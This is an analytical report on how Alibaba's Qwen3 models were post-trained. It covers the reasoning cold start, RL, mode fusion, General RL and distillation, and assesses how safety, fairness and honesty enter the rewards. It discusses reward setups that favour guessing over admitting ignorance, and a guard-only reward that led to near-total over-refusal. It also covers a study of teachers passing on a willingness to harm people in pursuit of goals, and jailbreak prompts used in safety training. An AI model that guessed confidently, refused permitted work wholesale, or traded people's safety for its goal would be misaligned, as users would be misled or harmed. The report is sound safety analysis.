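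To test this, they fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model with SFT, then trained it with different rewards. They used a strong reward model as the ground truth and to label the data for five weaker ones. They also compressed the strong model's scores to create a reward that ranked every response correctly but had a variance of only 0.111. In the first epochs, the policy improved more slowly with this reward than with less accurate reward models, such as one that ranked 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.630. Across the five weaker reward models and the compressed one, real improvement after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. With longer training, however, real quality levelled off sooner under the weaker reward models and could fall.

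These results give some support to Alibaba's decision to start with high-variance queries. But Razin and colleagues mainly used RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares responses to the same prompt but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO's division partly compensates for small score differences but amplifies noise. High variance also doesn't mean that the scores are right. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models, and training with the highest-variance one produced the largest increase in its own scores, but that model was inaccurate and did not produce the best policies.

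Ordering queries by variance may therefore have affected Alibaba's criteria unequally. Reward models can give a blatantly harmful answer and a refusal very different scores, so harmful queries that the policy sometimes complied with would tend to come early. If labellers often disagreed about which of two answers was fairer, the reward model would give the answers similar scores, and queries about bias would tend to come late.

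## Qwen3's first three stages: learning to reason, then merging two modes

Qwen2.5's general models got all their online feedback from a reward model. The two Qwen3 flagships, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, instead start with two stages of training on problems with checkable answers, and then learn to handle ordinary requests.

### The reasoning cold start

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy already writes at least occasionally, and a pre-trained model may seldom write long, careful solutions. The Qwen team therefore first showed it some through SFT. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, this "cold start" should use as few examples and training steps as possible, so that it teaches basic patterns of reasoning but leaves room for improvement in the next stage.

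The team collected problems in mathematics, code, logic, science and engineering, each with a verified answer or a set of code tests. It then had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the largest open assistant of the previous generation, remove problems that were hard to verify, such as those with several sub-questions and requests for general text. The team also dropped every problem that this older model could solve without writing out its reasoning, because a new model might learn to guess the answers to such problems. These invented queries show how the filter works:

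| Query | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can I mix bleach and vinegar to clean the bathroom? | Probably not | The older model probably knows the answer without reasoning |
| Write a fair summary of the debate about immigration. | No | It asks for general text |
| Find this triangle's area, then its perimeter, then its angles. | No | It contains several questions |
| For how many whole numbers n from 1 to 999 is n² + n + 1 divisible by 7? | Yes, if it is hard enough | It has one checkable answer |

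The filter therefore removes most questions about values, which have no answer key, along with the essays and poems. A hard question about the chemistry of a poisonous gas could still pass, but it would only train the model to answer correctly, regardless of who was asking.

Next, QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, wrote several solutions to each remaining problem. Where it kept failing, human annotators checked the accuracy of its responses. Where it succeeded at least once, the team rejected any response that:

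- gave a wrong final answer
- repeated itself substantially
- clearly guessed, without adequate reasoning
- reached one conclusion in its reasoning and gave another in its summary
- mixed languages or changed style inappropriately
- looked too similar to a problem that the team might use for validation.

The third and fourth rules go beyond correctness in a way that matters for truthfulness. The third rejects lucky guesses, which would pass a check against an answer key. The fourth removes solutions whose written reasoning would mislead a reader about how the model got its answer. Both rules apply here only to technical problems with known answers, so the examples can teach a model to justify an answer but, like Qwen2's mathematics data, they don't teach it to admit that it has none.

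The team trained on a selected subset of what was left and has not published its size.

### Reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems

For the second stage, the team assembled 3,995 query-verifier pairs, a small set compared with the roughly 66,000 problems for the Qwen2.5 mathematics models. The queries had to meet four conditions: they had not been used in the cold start, the cold-start model could learn from them, they were as hard as possible, and together they covered many sub-fields.

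The second and third conditions work against each other, but GRPO needs both because it learns nothing from a problem if all the responses get the same reward. The most useful problems are those the model solves some of the time.

The team found that large batches and many responses per query helped. It also trained "off-policy", meaning that some updates used responses from a slightly older version of the policy. This gets more training out of each response, but the two versions assign different probabilities to the same tokens, so the clipping in GRPO's objective can take effect.

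Another concern was entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are. For the next token, it is:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. The entropy is 0.69 if two tokens have a 50% chance each, but 0.06 if one has 99% and the other 1%. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because it keeps making successful choices more likely. If entropy falls too far, the model writes almost the same solution every time and stops finding better ones. The team kept entropy stable or rising slowly, which it considers crucial for stable training, but it has not published how.

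Over 170 training steps, Qwen3-235B-A22B's score on AIME'24 rose from 70.1 to 85.1. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students. The 2024 set has 30 questions, so the gain amounts to four or five more questions solved. The team did not manually adjust the training settings during the run.

This stage mainly rewards correctness. In *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, Junyang Lin, who used to lead the Qwen team, argues that developers concentrated on mathematics, code and logic because reinforcement learning at scale needs deterministic, stable feedback. Checkable problems, Lin argues, supply a much stronger signal than general preferences do, and reward "correctness rather than plausibility". On this account, harmlessness and fairness are missing from the stage because nobody had a reliable verifier for them.

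Rewarding correct answers can discourage a model from admitting what it doesn't know. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical reward for such training as binary, based on whether the final answer is right. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of guessing the answer to a problem. A guess earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. If one of eight responses guesses correctly and the other seven admit ignorance, GRPO reinforces the guess and makes the admissions less likely. The cold start filtered out obvious guesswork, but a verifier that checks only the final answer would still reward a correct guess. Alibaba has not published its verifiers, so we don't know whether they guard against this.

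### Merging the two modes

After the second stage, the model reasons at length before it answers, which is slow and expensive for a simple request such as "Translate 'good morning' into Welsh." Alibaba wanted one model that could either reason at length or answer directly, because that would be cheaper and simpler to run than two separate models. The third stage, thinking-mode fusion, is another round of SFT on a mixture of two kinds of examples.

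For the thinking examples, the team had the second-stage model solve the first-stage problems again and selected good solutions by rejection sampling. A model's own solutions are already likely under its current weights, so training on them changes it little. The team chose this method to avoid damaging the reasoning ability the model had just gained.

The non-thinking examples cover coding, mathematics, instruction following, multilingual tasks, creative writing, question answering and role-play, with extra translation tasks to help with less common languages. Safety was on the corresponding list for Qwen2 but isn't on this one, though this list may not be complete.

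The team used automatically generated checklists to judge the quality of non-thinking responses, but has published none of them. For the bleach question, a checklist might include items on whether the response says no, names the gas and has two sentences. A checklist can cover truth and safety as easily as format, and it can apply to requests that have no answer key. The weight given to values at this stage would depend on which items the generating model tended to write.

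In the team's description, the reasoning examples all come from technical problems, while the examples of ordinary conversation have no written reasoning. Unless the team added others, the model had not yet seen an example of how to reason about a dangerous or biased request, which may affect its behaviour.

### The templates and the flags

A chat template is the fixed format that marks where the user's message ends and where the response begins. Qwen3's template also marks off a "thinking block" at the start of each response. In the training examples, a flag in the user's message or in the system message (a developer's standing instructions) tells the model which mode to use. This invented example is far easier than the real problems:

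| Part of the example | Thinking mode | Non-thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Request, with flag | What is 17 × 24? /think | What is 17 × 24? /no_think |
| Thinking block | 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which makes 408. | (empty) |
| Answer | 408 | 408 |

The non-thinking example keeps the thinking block but leaves it empty, so that every response has the same structure. This also gives developers a second way to turn thinking off. Instead of using the flag, which the model has to obey, they can insert the empty block themselves. The model then continues after the block and has no opportunity to open its own.

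To make thinking the default, the team included some thinking examples without a flag. For longer conversations, it inserted several flags at random places in the user's messages and trained the model to follow the most recent one. If a user writes /no_think in the first message and /think in the third, the model should skip reasoning in its first two responses and reason in its third.

The flags worked fairly well after this stage. Qwen3-32B scored 88.7 on ThinkFollow, Alibaba's internal test of mode switching in conversations with randomly inserted flags. Its score rose to 98.9 after General RL, which rewards obeying the flags.

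Thinking makes a large difference to some abilities and almost none to others. On AIME'24, the finished Qwen3-235B-A22B scores 85.7 with thinking and 40.1 without. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, it scores 83.4 with thinking and 83.2 without.

### The thinking budget

Users can also limit how long the model thinks. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the software stops it and inserts a sentence in the model's voice that mentions the user's limited time and continues, "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now." A marker then closes the thinking block, and the model answers from the reasoning it has completed.

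The Qwen team says it did not explicitly train the model to answer after partial reasoning. The team believes this ability emerged from merging the two modes, since the model had learned to answer both after complete reasoning and after none. Qwen3-235B-A22B's scores on four tests of mathematics, coding and science rise smoothly as the thinking budget grows.

The curves show that the budget works, but not that fusion is the reason. To test that, the team would have to interrupt the second-stage model in the same way and compare the results, because a model that has only ever reasoned at length might also give a reasonable answer when told that time is up.

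The inserted sentence also commits the model to giving a solution, however little progress it has made. A more cautious wording could prompt the model to add that it hadn't finished checking. The team reports accuracy at different budgets but not whether the model becomes less confident when its reasoning is cut short.

### How well the two modes stay apart

A model may obey the flag and still reason. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller models that learned both modes by distillation, with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant, which has no thinking mode. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, average length in tokens and the total count of words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which are typical of a model reconsidering its work. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

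| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 59.9% / 703 / 0 | 82.9% / 958 / 646 | 92.8% / 4,384 / 83,703 |
| AIME24 | 6.7% / 1,729 / 0 | 24.0% / 4,062 / 184 | 63.3% / 11,395 / 12,184 |
| GPQA | 30.2% / 775 / 0 | 47.9% / 1,365 / 616 | 59.1% / 7,451 / 66,152 |

With thinking off, Qwen3-8B left the thinking block empty but sometimes reasoned in the answer itself. On one geometry problem, it worked through numbered steps, wrote "Wait", reported a mistake and then gave the wrong answer, 51. With thinking on, it gave the correct answer, 113.

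The leak exists but is small. After adjusting for length, the hesitation words were 20 to 28 times rarer with thinking off than with it on. The prompt for the geometry problem also told the model to reason step by step, which partly explains the long answer. The accuracy gap between the two generations on MATH500 is probably smaller than the table shows, because Wang and colleagues report 75.0% for the older model elsewhere in the same paper.

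They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on both modes to find out what helps the model keep them separate. More data, different questions for each mode, and a larger share of non-thinking examples all helped. They also compared two training orders, one that mixes both modes from the start and Alibaba's, which trains on thinking first and the mixture second. The table gives accuracy and average length on MATH500 with thinking off.

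| Training examples | Mixed from the start | Thinking first |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 60.1% / 2,214 | 47.3% / 871 |
| 40,000 | 62.1% / 1,438 | 43.5% / 799 |
| 80,000 | 63.2% / 1,086 | 51.9% / 640 |
| 140,000 | 63.9% / 776 | 63.6% / 586 |

Alibaba's order made answers shorter at every dataset size, but it also made them much less accurate with up to 80,000 examples. The loss almost disappeared only with the largest dataset. Even then, the researchers' preferred recipe did poorly on MMLU-STEM, a broader test of science and mathematics. Compared with an ordinary mixture of 80,000 examples, it halved the length of non-thinking answers but lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 60.6%. Some of the reasoning that leaked into the answers had evidently been useful, so separating the modes more cleanly doesn't always help the user.

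Learning two modes can also weaken the thinking mode. When Wang and colleagues trained a pre-trained Qwen2.5 model on both thinking and non-thinking examples, its thinking accuracy on MATH500 was 86.1%, compared with 86.7% after training on thinking examples alone. For a Llama model, the figures were 72.2% and 85.5%. The two datasets were the same size, so the mixed one contained only about 44,000 thinking examples instead of 80,000, which may explain part of the loss.

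In *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) avoided this problem by training Qwen3-4B on a fixed 1,500 thinking examples while varying the number of non-thinking examples from 375 to 6,000. Averaged over three training orders, thinking accuracy was 22.4% with the fewest non-thinking examples and 19.9% with the most. Non-thinking accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 70.1%. Across all their settings, accuracy in one mode tended to be lower when accuracy in the other was higher (correlation −0.58). But the experiment covered only mathematics and started from a finished model that already had both modes, so it is weaker evidence about Alibaba's original fusion than about further training of Qwen3.

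Further training can also make the two modes more alike. Adhinarta and colleagues studied a method in which a Qwen3 model, with thinking on and a worked solution in its prompt, teaches a copy of itself with thinking off. The solution had little effect on the teacher's predictions. The copy improved mostly by picking up thinking-mode behaviour.

### Separate models, then both modes again

Alibaba dropped the merged design within about three months. On 21 July 2025 it released Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, which has only the non-thinking mode. A thinking-only version followed on 25 July, and the 30-billion-parameter model got the same two updates on 29 and 30 July, according to Willison (2025). The large model's thinking-only version generates longer reasoning than before, and Qwen recommends it for highly complex problems.

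In a post on X quoted by VentureBeat, the Qwen team announced that, after talking with users, it had decided to train the two kinds of model separately "so we can get the best quality possible".

Lin's essay explains this more fully. It is a personal account written after Lin left Alibaba, according to the headline of TMTPost's *离职阿里后,林俊旸首次复盘千问得失*. Lin considers the data the hardest part of merging, because the two modes call for different behaviour. A good non-thinking model is direct, brief, fast and careful about format, while a good thinking model uses more tokens and explores alternatives to reach a correct answer. Unless the data is carefully selected, the thinking becomes bloated and indecisive, and the direct answers become less crisp and less reliable. "We did not get everything right," Lin writes. Many business customers also wanted cheap, predictable answers for large batches of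 routine work, and a merged model gave them no obvious benefit.

Lin did not mention harmlessness or fairness in either description, but was explaining how the modes differ and would have had no reason to list qualities that both should share.

The separate non-thinking model scored much higher than the old non-thinking mode on most of the tests that Qwen published with it:

| Test | Old non-thinking mode | Separate model |
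|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 24.7 | 70.3 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 12.2 | 54.3 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (answers to difficult prompts) | 52.0 | 79.2 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83.2 | 88.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 59.6 | 57.3 |

These gains can't all come from separating the modes. Removing a thinking mode doesn't add facts, so the jump on SimpleQA suggests that Alibaba also changed the training data or the method. The AIME25 result is surprisingly close to the 81.5 that the original model scored with thinking on, possibly because the new model writes more of its reasoning in the answer, which doesn't require a thinking block. Without a merged model trained on the same new data, we can't tell how much the separation contributed.

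Lin describes merging the modes, rather than keeping separate models, as the right idea in principle, and cites Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 as models that combined them. In Lin's view, a successfully merged model would offer a smooth range of effort and ideally choose the right amount for each request, whereas in Qwen3 the user makes that choice with flags.

Qwen3.5 again has both modes in one model. *How to Turn Thinking Mode On or Off for Qwen3.5 Models*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, explains how to switch between them in several programs for running models. Thinking is on by default, and in August 2026 an engineer recorded in a log entry, *Lesson*, that three experiments had failed because the code didn't turn it off. One limited responses to 200 tokens, and all 1,512 responses ended while the model was still planning. Qwen3.5's technical report was still forthcoming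 in November 2026, so it isn't clear whether Alibaba returned to thinking-mode fusion or combined the modes another way.

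## Qwen3's General RL stage and the smaller models that skip it

Up to this point, reinforcement learning had rewarded the two Qwen3 flagships only for solving problems with checkable answers. The fourth stage, General RL, extends it to ordinary requests. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the team built a reward system for more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. The tasks fall into five areas (the examples are invented):

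| Target area | What the team wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Obey requirements about content, format, length and structured output | Answer the bleach question in two sentences |
| Format following | Obey the thinking flags and mark off the reasoning from the answer | Leave the thinking block empty after /no_think |
| Preference alignment | Be helpful and engaging on open-ended requests, in a good style | Write a speech for a friend's wedding |
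| Agent ability | Call tools correctly over many steps | Look up a train, read the result and book a seat |
| Specialised scenarios | Meet the needs of one particular use | Answer from a supplied document without inventing details |

When training on agent tasks, the model works through each task from start to finish, and a real software environment responds to each tool call. If the model books a train for the wrong date, for example, it has to continue from that booking in the next step.

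None of the five areas is named for safety or bias. The team describes only a few of the tasks, so others may concern harm. A task with a different name could also penalise harmful answers. For example, a labeller comparing two answers about household chemicals might mark down dangerous advice as unhelpful.

The clearest reward for truthfulness is in the last area, retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. The team rewards answers that are accurate and fit the context, to reduce hallucination (inventing facts). Suppose a customer asks about returning opened software, and the shop's policy allows returns within 30 days but doesn't mention opened software. The truthful answer is that the policy doesn't cover it. A model rewarded for such answers learns to notice when it lacks information, which reasoning RL may discourage.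 But the reward could also favour answers that repeat a document's errors, and a model that learns to admit gaps in a document may still invent facts when it has no document.

### Three types of reward

The first type is a rule, a verifier like those in reasoning RL. The team uses rules to check instruction following and format because well-designed ones are precise and hard to exploit. A rule about length or format can't detect harm, and the team mentions no rule for harmlessness. Developers could write one, such as a rule that looks for "I can't help with that" after a request they have marked as dangerous, but it would miss refusals worded differently and pass responses that refuse and then comply anyway.

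For the second type, the team writes or collects a reference answer and prompts Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to score the response against it. If the reference is "No, the mixture releases chlorine gas", a response that begins "Please don't" can still get full marks, whereas a rule that looks for the word "no" would reject it. The score depends on the quality of both the reference and the judge, and if the reference contains a mistake, responses are graded against that mistake.

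This second type of reward could favor harmlessness without mentioning it. If the reference answer to a dangerous request is a refusal, responses that comply will score badly. The judge might also mark down harmful responses independently of the reference, because it went through Qwen2.5's post-training and probably learned some of the preferences behind it. That effect may be small if the judge follows the reference closely.

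The third type is a reward model trained on human preferences, which scores responses without a reference answer. It can judge a wedding speech, which has no correct answer, but it can miss a factual error that the labellers missed. This reward is the most likely way for harmlessness and fairness to affect General RL, because people comparing a safe answer with a dangerous one will often choose the safe one. The team does not say whether its labellers still used the six criteria from Qwen2.5. It names two benefits of this reward, engagement and helpfulness, and Qwen2.5's definition of helpfulness already covered both.

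A reward can train a model to be harmless only on tasks where it can detect harm. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a request with a word limit, and a rule gives 1 to the four that meet the limit and 0 to the others. If the team uses GRPO as in the second stage, all four get an advantage of +0.94, even if one of them contains dangerous advice. The balance between values and format therefore depends heavily on how many queries each type of reward scores. Alibaba has not disclosed those numbers or how it puts the different rewards on a common scale.

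### What fusion and General RL changed

The team tested Qwen3-32B after each of the last three stages. The table lists the score with thinking on first, then the score with thinking off. At the end of the reasoning RL stage, the model had only a thinking mode.

| Test | Reasoning RL | Thinking-mode fusion | General RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFactQA (questions with false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 / 64.3 | 68.1 / 66.4 |
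| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 / 78.4 | 85.0 / 83.2 |
| LengthCtrl (creative writing to a set length) | 62.6 | 70.6 / 84.9 | 73.5 / 87.3 |
| ToolUse (calling tools) | 63.3 | 70.4 / 73.2 | 85.5 / 86.5 |
| BFCL v3 (calling tools) | 69.0 | 68.4 / 61.5 | 70.3 / 63.0 |
| Arena-Hard (answers to difficult prompts) | 86.8 | 89.4 / 88.5 | 93.8 / 92.8 |
| AIME'24 (competition mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 / 28.5 | 81.4 / 31.0 |
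| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 / 31.1 | 65.7 / 31.3 |

General RL's largest gain was on ToolUse, one of Alibaba's internal tests, where the score with thinking on rose by 15.1 points. On BFCL, a public test of tool use, it rose by only 1.9. ToolUse also gives credit for correct formats and parameters, so it may be closer to what the rewards measured. With thinking on, instruction following improved by 6.6 points on IFEval and 8.4 on a multilingual test.

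CounterFactQA, another internal test, is the only one of the 13 tests in this comparison that mainly measures truthfulness, and none measures harm or bias. Its questions contain false premises. An invented example is "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?", to which a good answer is that she won only two. With thinking on, the score rose by 17.7 points over the two stages, and about three-fifths of that gain came from fusion, which is supervised training. So good examples seem to have helped the model reject false premises more than General RL's rewards did. The low starting score might mean that reasoning RL had taught the model to answer even when a question's premise is false, but there is no earlier score to check this against.

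Reasoning suffered slightly. With thinking on, the model lost 2.4 points on AIME'24, equivalent to less than one of the 30 questions, and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench. The team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and it accepted the loss to make the model more versatile. Alibaba gave up a little mathematics and coding performance for better instruction following, tool use and general answers. This is rare direct evidence of its priorities, though it doesn't show what Alibaba would give up for safety.

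### Strong-to-weak distillation

Six of the eight Qwen3 models skipped this process. Five have between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The sixth, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion but uses only about 3 billion for each token. All six learned in two phases from one of the two flagships, Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B.

In the first, off-policy phase, the teacher writes responses with thinking on and off, and the student learns to imitate them. This gives the student basic reasoning skills and the ability to switch between the two modes. In the second, on-policy phase, the student writes its own responses and learns to predict each next token as the teacher would, so it gets corrections for its own mistakes, including ones the teacher would never make.

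The training objective is to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The team doesn't specify which of its two directions it used. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of how unwanted traits spread between models, describes on-policy distillation with the reverse version, which for one token is:

$$D = \sum_v \pi_S(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

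Here $\pi_S(v)$ and $\pi_T(v)$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token $v$, given the same text so far. Suppose a user asks how to make chlorine gas to use against a neighbour, and a response can begin only with "Sorry", which leads to a refusal, or "First", which leads to instructions.

| Teacher's chance of "Sorry" | Student's chance of "Sorry" | $D$ | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
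| 90% | 50% | 0.51 | Student refuses more |
| 90% | 80% | 0.04 | Student refuses slightly more |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | None |
| 50% | 90% | 0.37 | Student refuses less |

The main difference from reinforcement learning, shown in the last row, is that nothing in this objective favours a safe response over a harmful one. A student that is more cautious than its teacher therefore becomes less cautious. But a student that never refuses at first can still learn to, as long as it trains on dangerous requests. Under GRPO it would learn nothing from eight equally harmful responses, whereas here the teacher supplies a correction for every token. Alibaba has not published the prompts, so we don't know whether they included such requests.

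The Qwen team reports that distillation needs only a tenth of the GPU-hours of the four-stage method. Its published comparison is narrower, covering reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation on mathematics and code, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model after the first phase. The numbers in brackets are the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Training | AIME'24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | GPU-hours |
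|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 (90.0) | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation was better on every test and took a tenth of the time, not counting the teacher's training. Reinforcement learning made the model more reliable on AIME problems it could already sometimes solve. Distillation did the same and also let it solve one more of the 30 problems. The comparison supports Alibaba's choice for technical subjects, where the teacher is clearly better than the student, but it includes no results for refusals, honesty or bias. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that evaluations of distillation commonly focus on a student's skills and do not assess whether traits such as safety also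 transfer.

### Whether refusals pass from teacher to student

Some outside tests allow a rough comparison of Qwen3 models with and without General RL. *SafetyFlow* (2025) reports how often 20 models gave harmful responses on a benchmark of 23,446 prompts covering subjects such as toxicity, bias and malicious use. Qwen3-32B, which went through all four stages, had a rate of 10.7%, while the distilled 14B and 8B models had rates of 10.4% and 12.1%. On the bias prompts, the rates were 11.0%, 10.8% and 12.4%, respectively. These differences are small compared with the range across all 20 models, from 4.7% to 38.1%.

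The students may have learned their caution from the teacher, or all three models may be cautious because their pre-training was similar. The researchers may also have tested versions without post-training, since they describe Qwen3 as trained only to predict text. If so, the scores provide no evidence about distillation.

Much smaller distilled models do worse on safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested four distilled Qwen3 models on harmful requests. The table shows how often another model judged their final answers unsafe.

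| Parameters | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

All four models went through the same kind of distillation, but with thinking off, the smallest gave unsafe answers about two and a half times as often as the largest. A very small model may lack the capacity to recognise harmful requests in all their forms, however good its teacher is. The trend is not perfectly regular, and the researchers ran the two larger models in a compressed form. They did not test either teacher, so we can't calculate how much less safe the students are than their teachers.

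Thinking made the answers less safe at every size, although the difference for the largest model was not quite statistically significant. This fits Qwen3's thinking-mode fusion, where the reasoning examples came from technical problems. A model that has seen reasoning used mainly to solve problems may treat a harmful request as another problem to solve. But if the teacher models have the same weakness, the student models may have learned it from them.

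A teacher model can also pass on its values through its answers to unrelated questions. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid it. They then trained students on each teacher's correct answers to ordinary science and reasoning questions. The students were built on three other base models, one of them from the Qwen2.5 generation. They tested the students on scenarios in which an AI agent must choose between its goal and people's safety. A Qwen2.5 student avoided harm in 58.7% of scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher, and in 31.0% after learning from the other one. This 28-point gap was almost as large as the 31-point gap between the teachers.

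The effect was weaker in on-policy distillation, the method closest to Alibaba's second phase. The same student avoided harm in 35.8% of scenarios when trained with the cautious teacher and 28.4% with the other. For a student from IBM's Granite family, the figures were 42.5% and 33.4%. Much of the effect in the off-policy experiment came from the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen different words. These were often everyday words such as "how" or "rather", so checking the training data for harmful content would not reveal them.

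Tang and Yen found no consistent effect on two standard tests of refusal, but their teacher models scored almost the same on those tests, so there was little difference to pass on. The experiment suggests that Alibaba's student models could have absorbed some of their teachers' attitudes even from mathematics prompts, but it doesn't show whether they would also have learned to refuse.

Distillation can also weaken a student model's existing refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that students with prior safety training became better at harmless tasks but complied with more harmful requests. Alibaba's students started as pre-trained models, which had less refusal behavior to weaken, so the finding matters more for someone who uses a finished Qwen assistant as the student.

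A student also does not have to copy a teacher's excessive caution. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a teacher so strongly towards safety that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The paper's version of on-policy distillation passed on the teacher's safe behaviour without making the student over-refuse. The method is more targeted than anything Alibaba describes for Qwen3.

### Why honesty may be harder to pass on

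An honest answer depends on what the student itself has learned. Suppose a large teacher has learned when a bridge opened and a small student hasn't. The first phase trains the student to imitate the teacher's confident answer without the knowledge to support it. In the second phase, the student may write "I'm not sure", but the teacher gives those words a low probability, so training makes them less likely. The student can end up sounding as certain as its teacher while being wrong more often.

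*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) makes this argument formally, showing that on-policy distillation pushes a student towards overconfidence when the teacher has information the student lacks. The paper analyses teachers with extra material in their prompts. Alibaba doesn't report using such teachers, but a larger model's greater knowledge could plausibly have a similar effect. The paper's proposed remedy is to have the student attempt each question several times and train its stated confidence to match its success rate.

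There is little direct evidence either way. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a student does not necessarily inherit its teacher's calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Its literature review found no test of whether on-policy distillation improves calibration.

### Adding a safety reward to a distilled model

Later in 2025, the Qwen team showed how much safety training could still add to one of its distilled models. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduces a family of models that classify text as safe, unsafe or controversial. The team used one of them as a reward for Qwen3-4B and compared two designs. The guard-only reward gives 1 if both the reasoning and the answer are safe, and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward also uses $h$, a helpfulness score from a reward model built on WorldPM:

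$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\,h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\,h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the chlorine example, suppose instructions for making the gas have a helpfulness score of 6, a curt refusal has −2, and advice on settling the dispute has 3. If the guard model doesn't count the advice as a refusal, the rewards are −10, −5 and 3 respectively. An unsafe answer can't get a reward above −10, however helpful it is. This ranking can fail, because a refusal with a helpfulness score of −12 would get a reward of −12 and rank below an unsafe answer at −10, but it usually holds if such low scores are rare.

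The team trained on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes prompts designed to trick models. It dropped every prompt whose eight responses were all safe or all unsafe, since these teach the policy nothing about safety. It then tested the model on other prompts from the same dataset. To avoid rewarding the model for exploiting the guard's mistakes, it used two other models as judges: Qwen3-235B-Instruct and WildGuard. These are the results with thinking on:

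| Qwen3-4B | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusal rate | Arena-Hard v2 | AIME25 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 13.7 | 65.6 | 55.9 |
| Guard-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 11.7 | 66.3 | 53.1 |
| Hybrid reward | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 16.6 | 63.5 | 51.2 |

With the guard-only reward, the model became safe by refusing almost everything. The hybrid reward achieved most of the same safety improvement without increasing refusals, and it also improved answer quality on Arena-Hard v2. However, scores fell by 2.1 points on AIME25 and 4.7 on GPQA, larger drops than the team's summary that the model "retains high general capability" suggests. The two judges' safety scores for the new model also differ by 14 points.

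The original Qwen3-4B was thus unsafe on many of these prompts, even though a model of its size could do much better. Distillation had left out safety behaviour that the model could learn from a direct reward. Part of the gain may be due to the similarity between the training and test prompts. This reward explicitly puts safety ahead of helpfulness, and the team describes nothing like it for General RL.

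### Rewards in Qwen3-Omni and Qwen3-VL

Two related models from 2025, Qwen3-Omni and Qwen3-VL, use simpler versions of the Qwen3 reward system. Both handle text, images and video, and Qwen3-Omni also handles sound and can reply in speech. Both go through SFT, then strong-to-weak distillation, then reinforcement learning with their own rewards.

| | Qwen3 flagships | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
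| Rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model as judge | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with a reference answer | Qwen3 or Qwen2.5-VL, with a reference answer where one applies | Qwen3 or Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, with a reference answer |
| Reward model trained on human preferences | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned for this stage |
| Stated aim for truthfulness | Fewer hallucinations when answering from documents | None beyond correct answers | Factual accuracy and fewer false assumptions |
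| Stated aim for harm or bias | None | None | None |

According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the judge scores tasks that have no objective measure. Where there is also no reference answer, its scores depend on its instructions and whatever standards it learned in its own post-training. A Qwen3 judge can then pass on its preferences to Qwen3-Omni, as Qwen2.5 may have done with Qwen3. If Alibaba did drop the separate human-preference reward, labellers' views on harm or fairness would reach the new model only indirectly at this stage.

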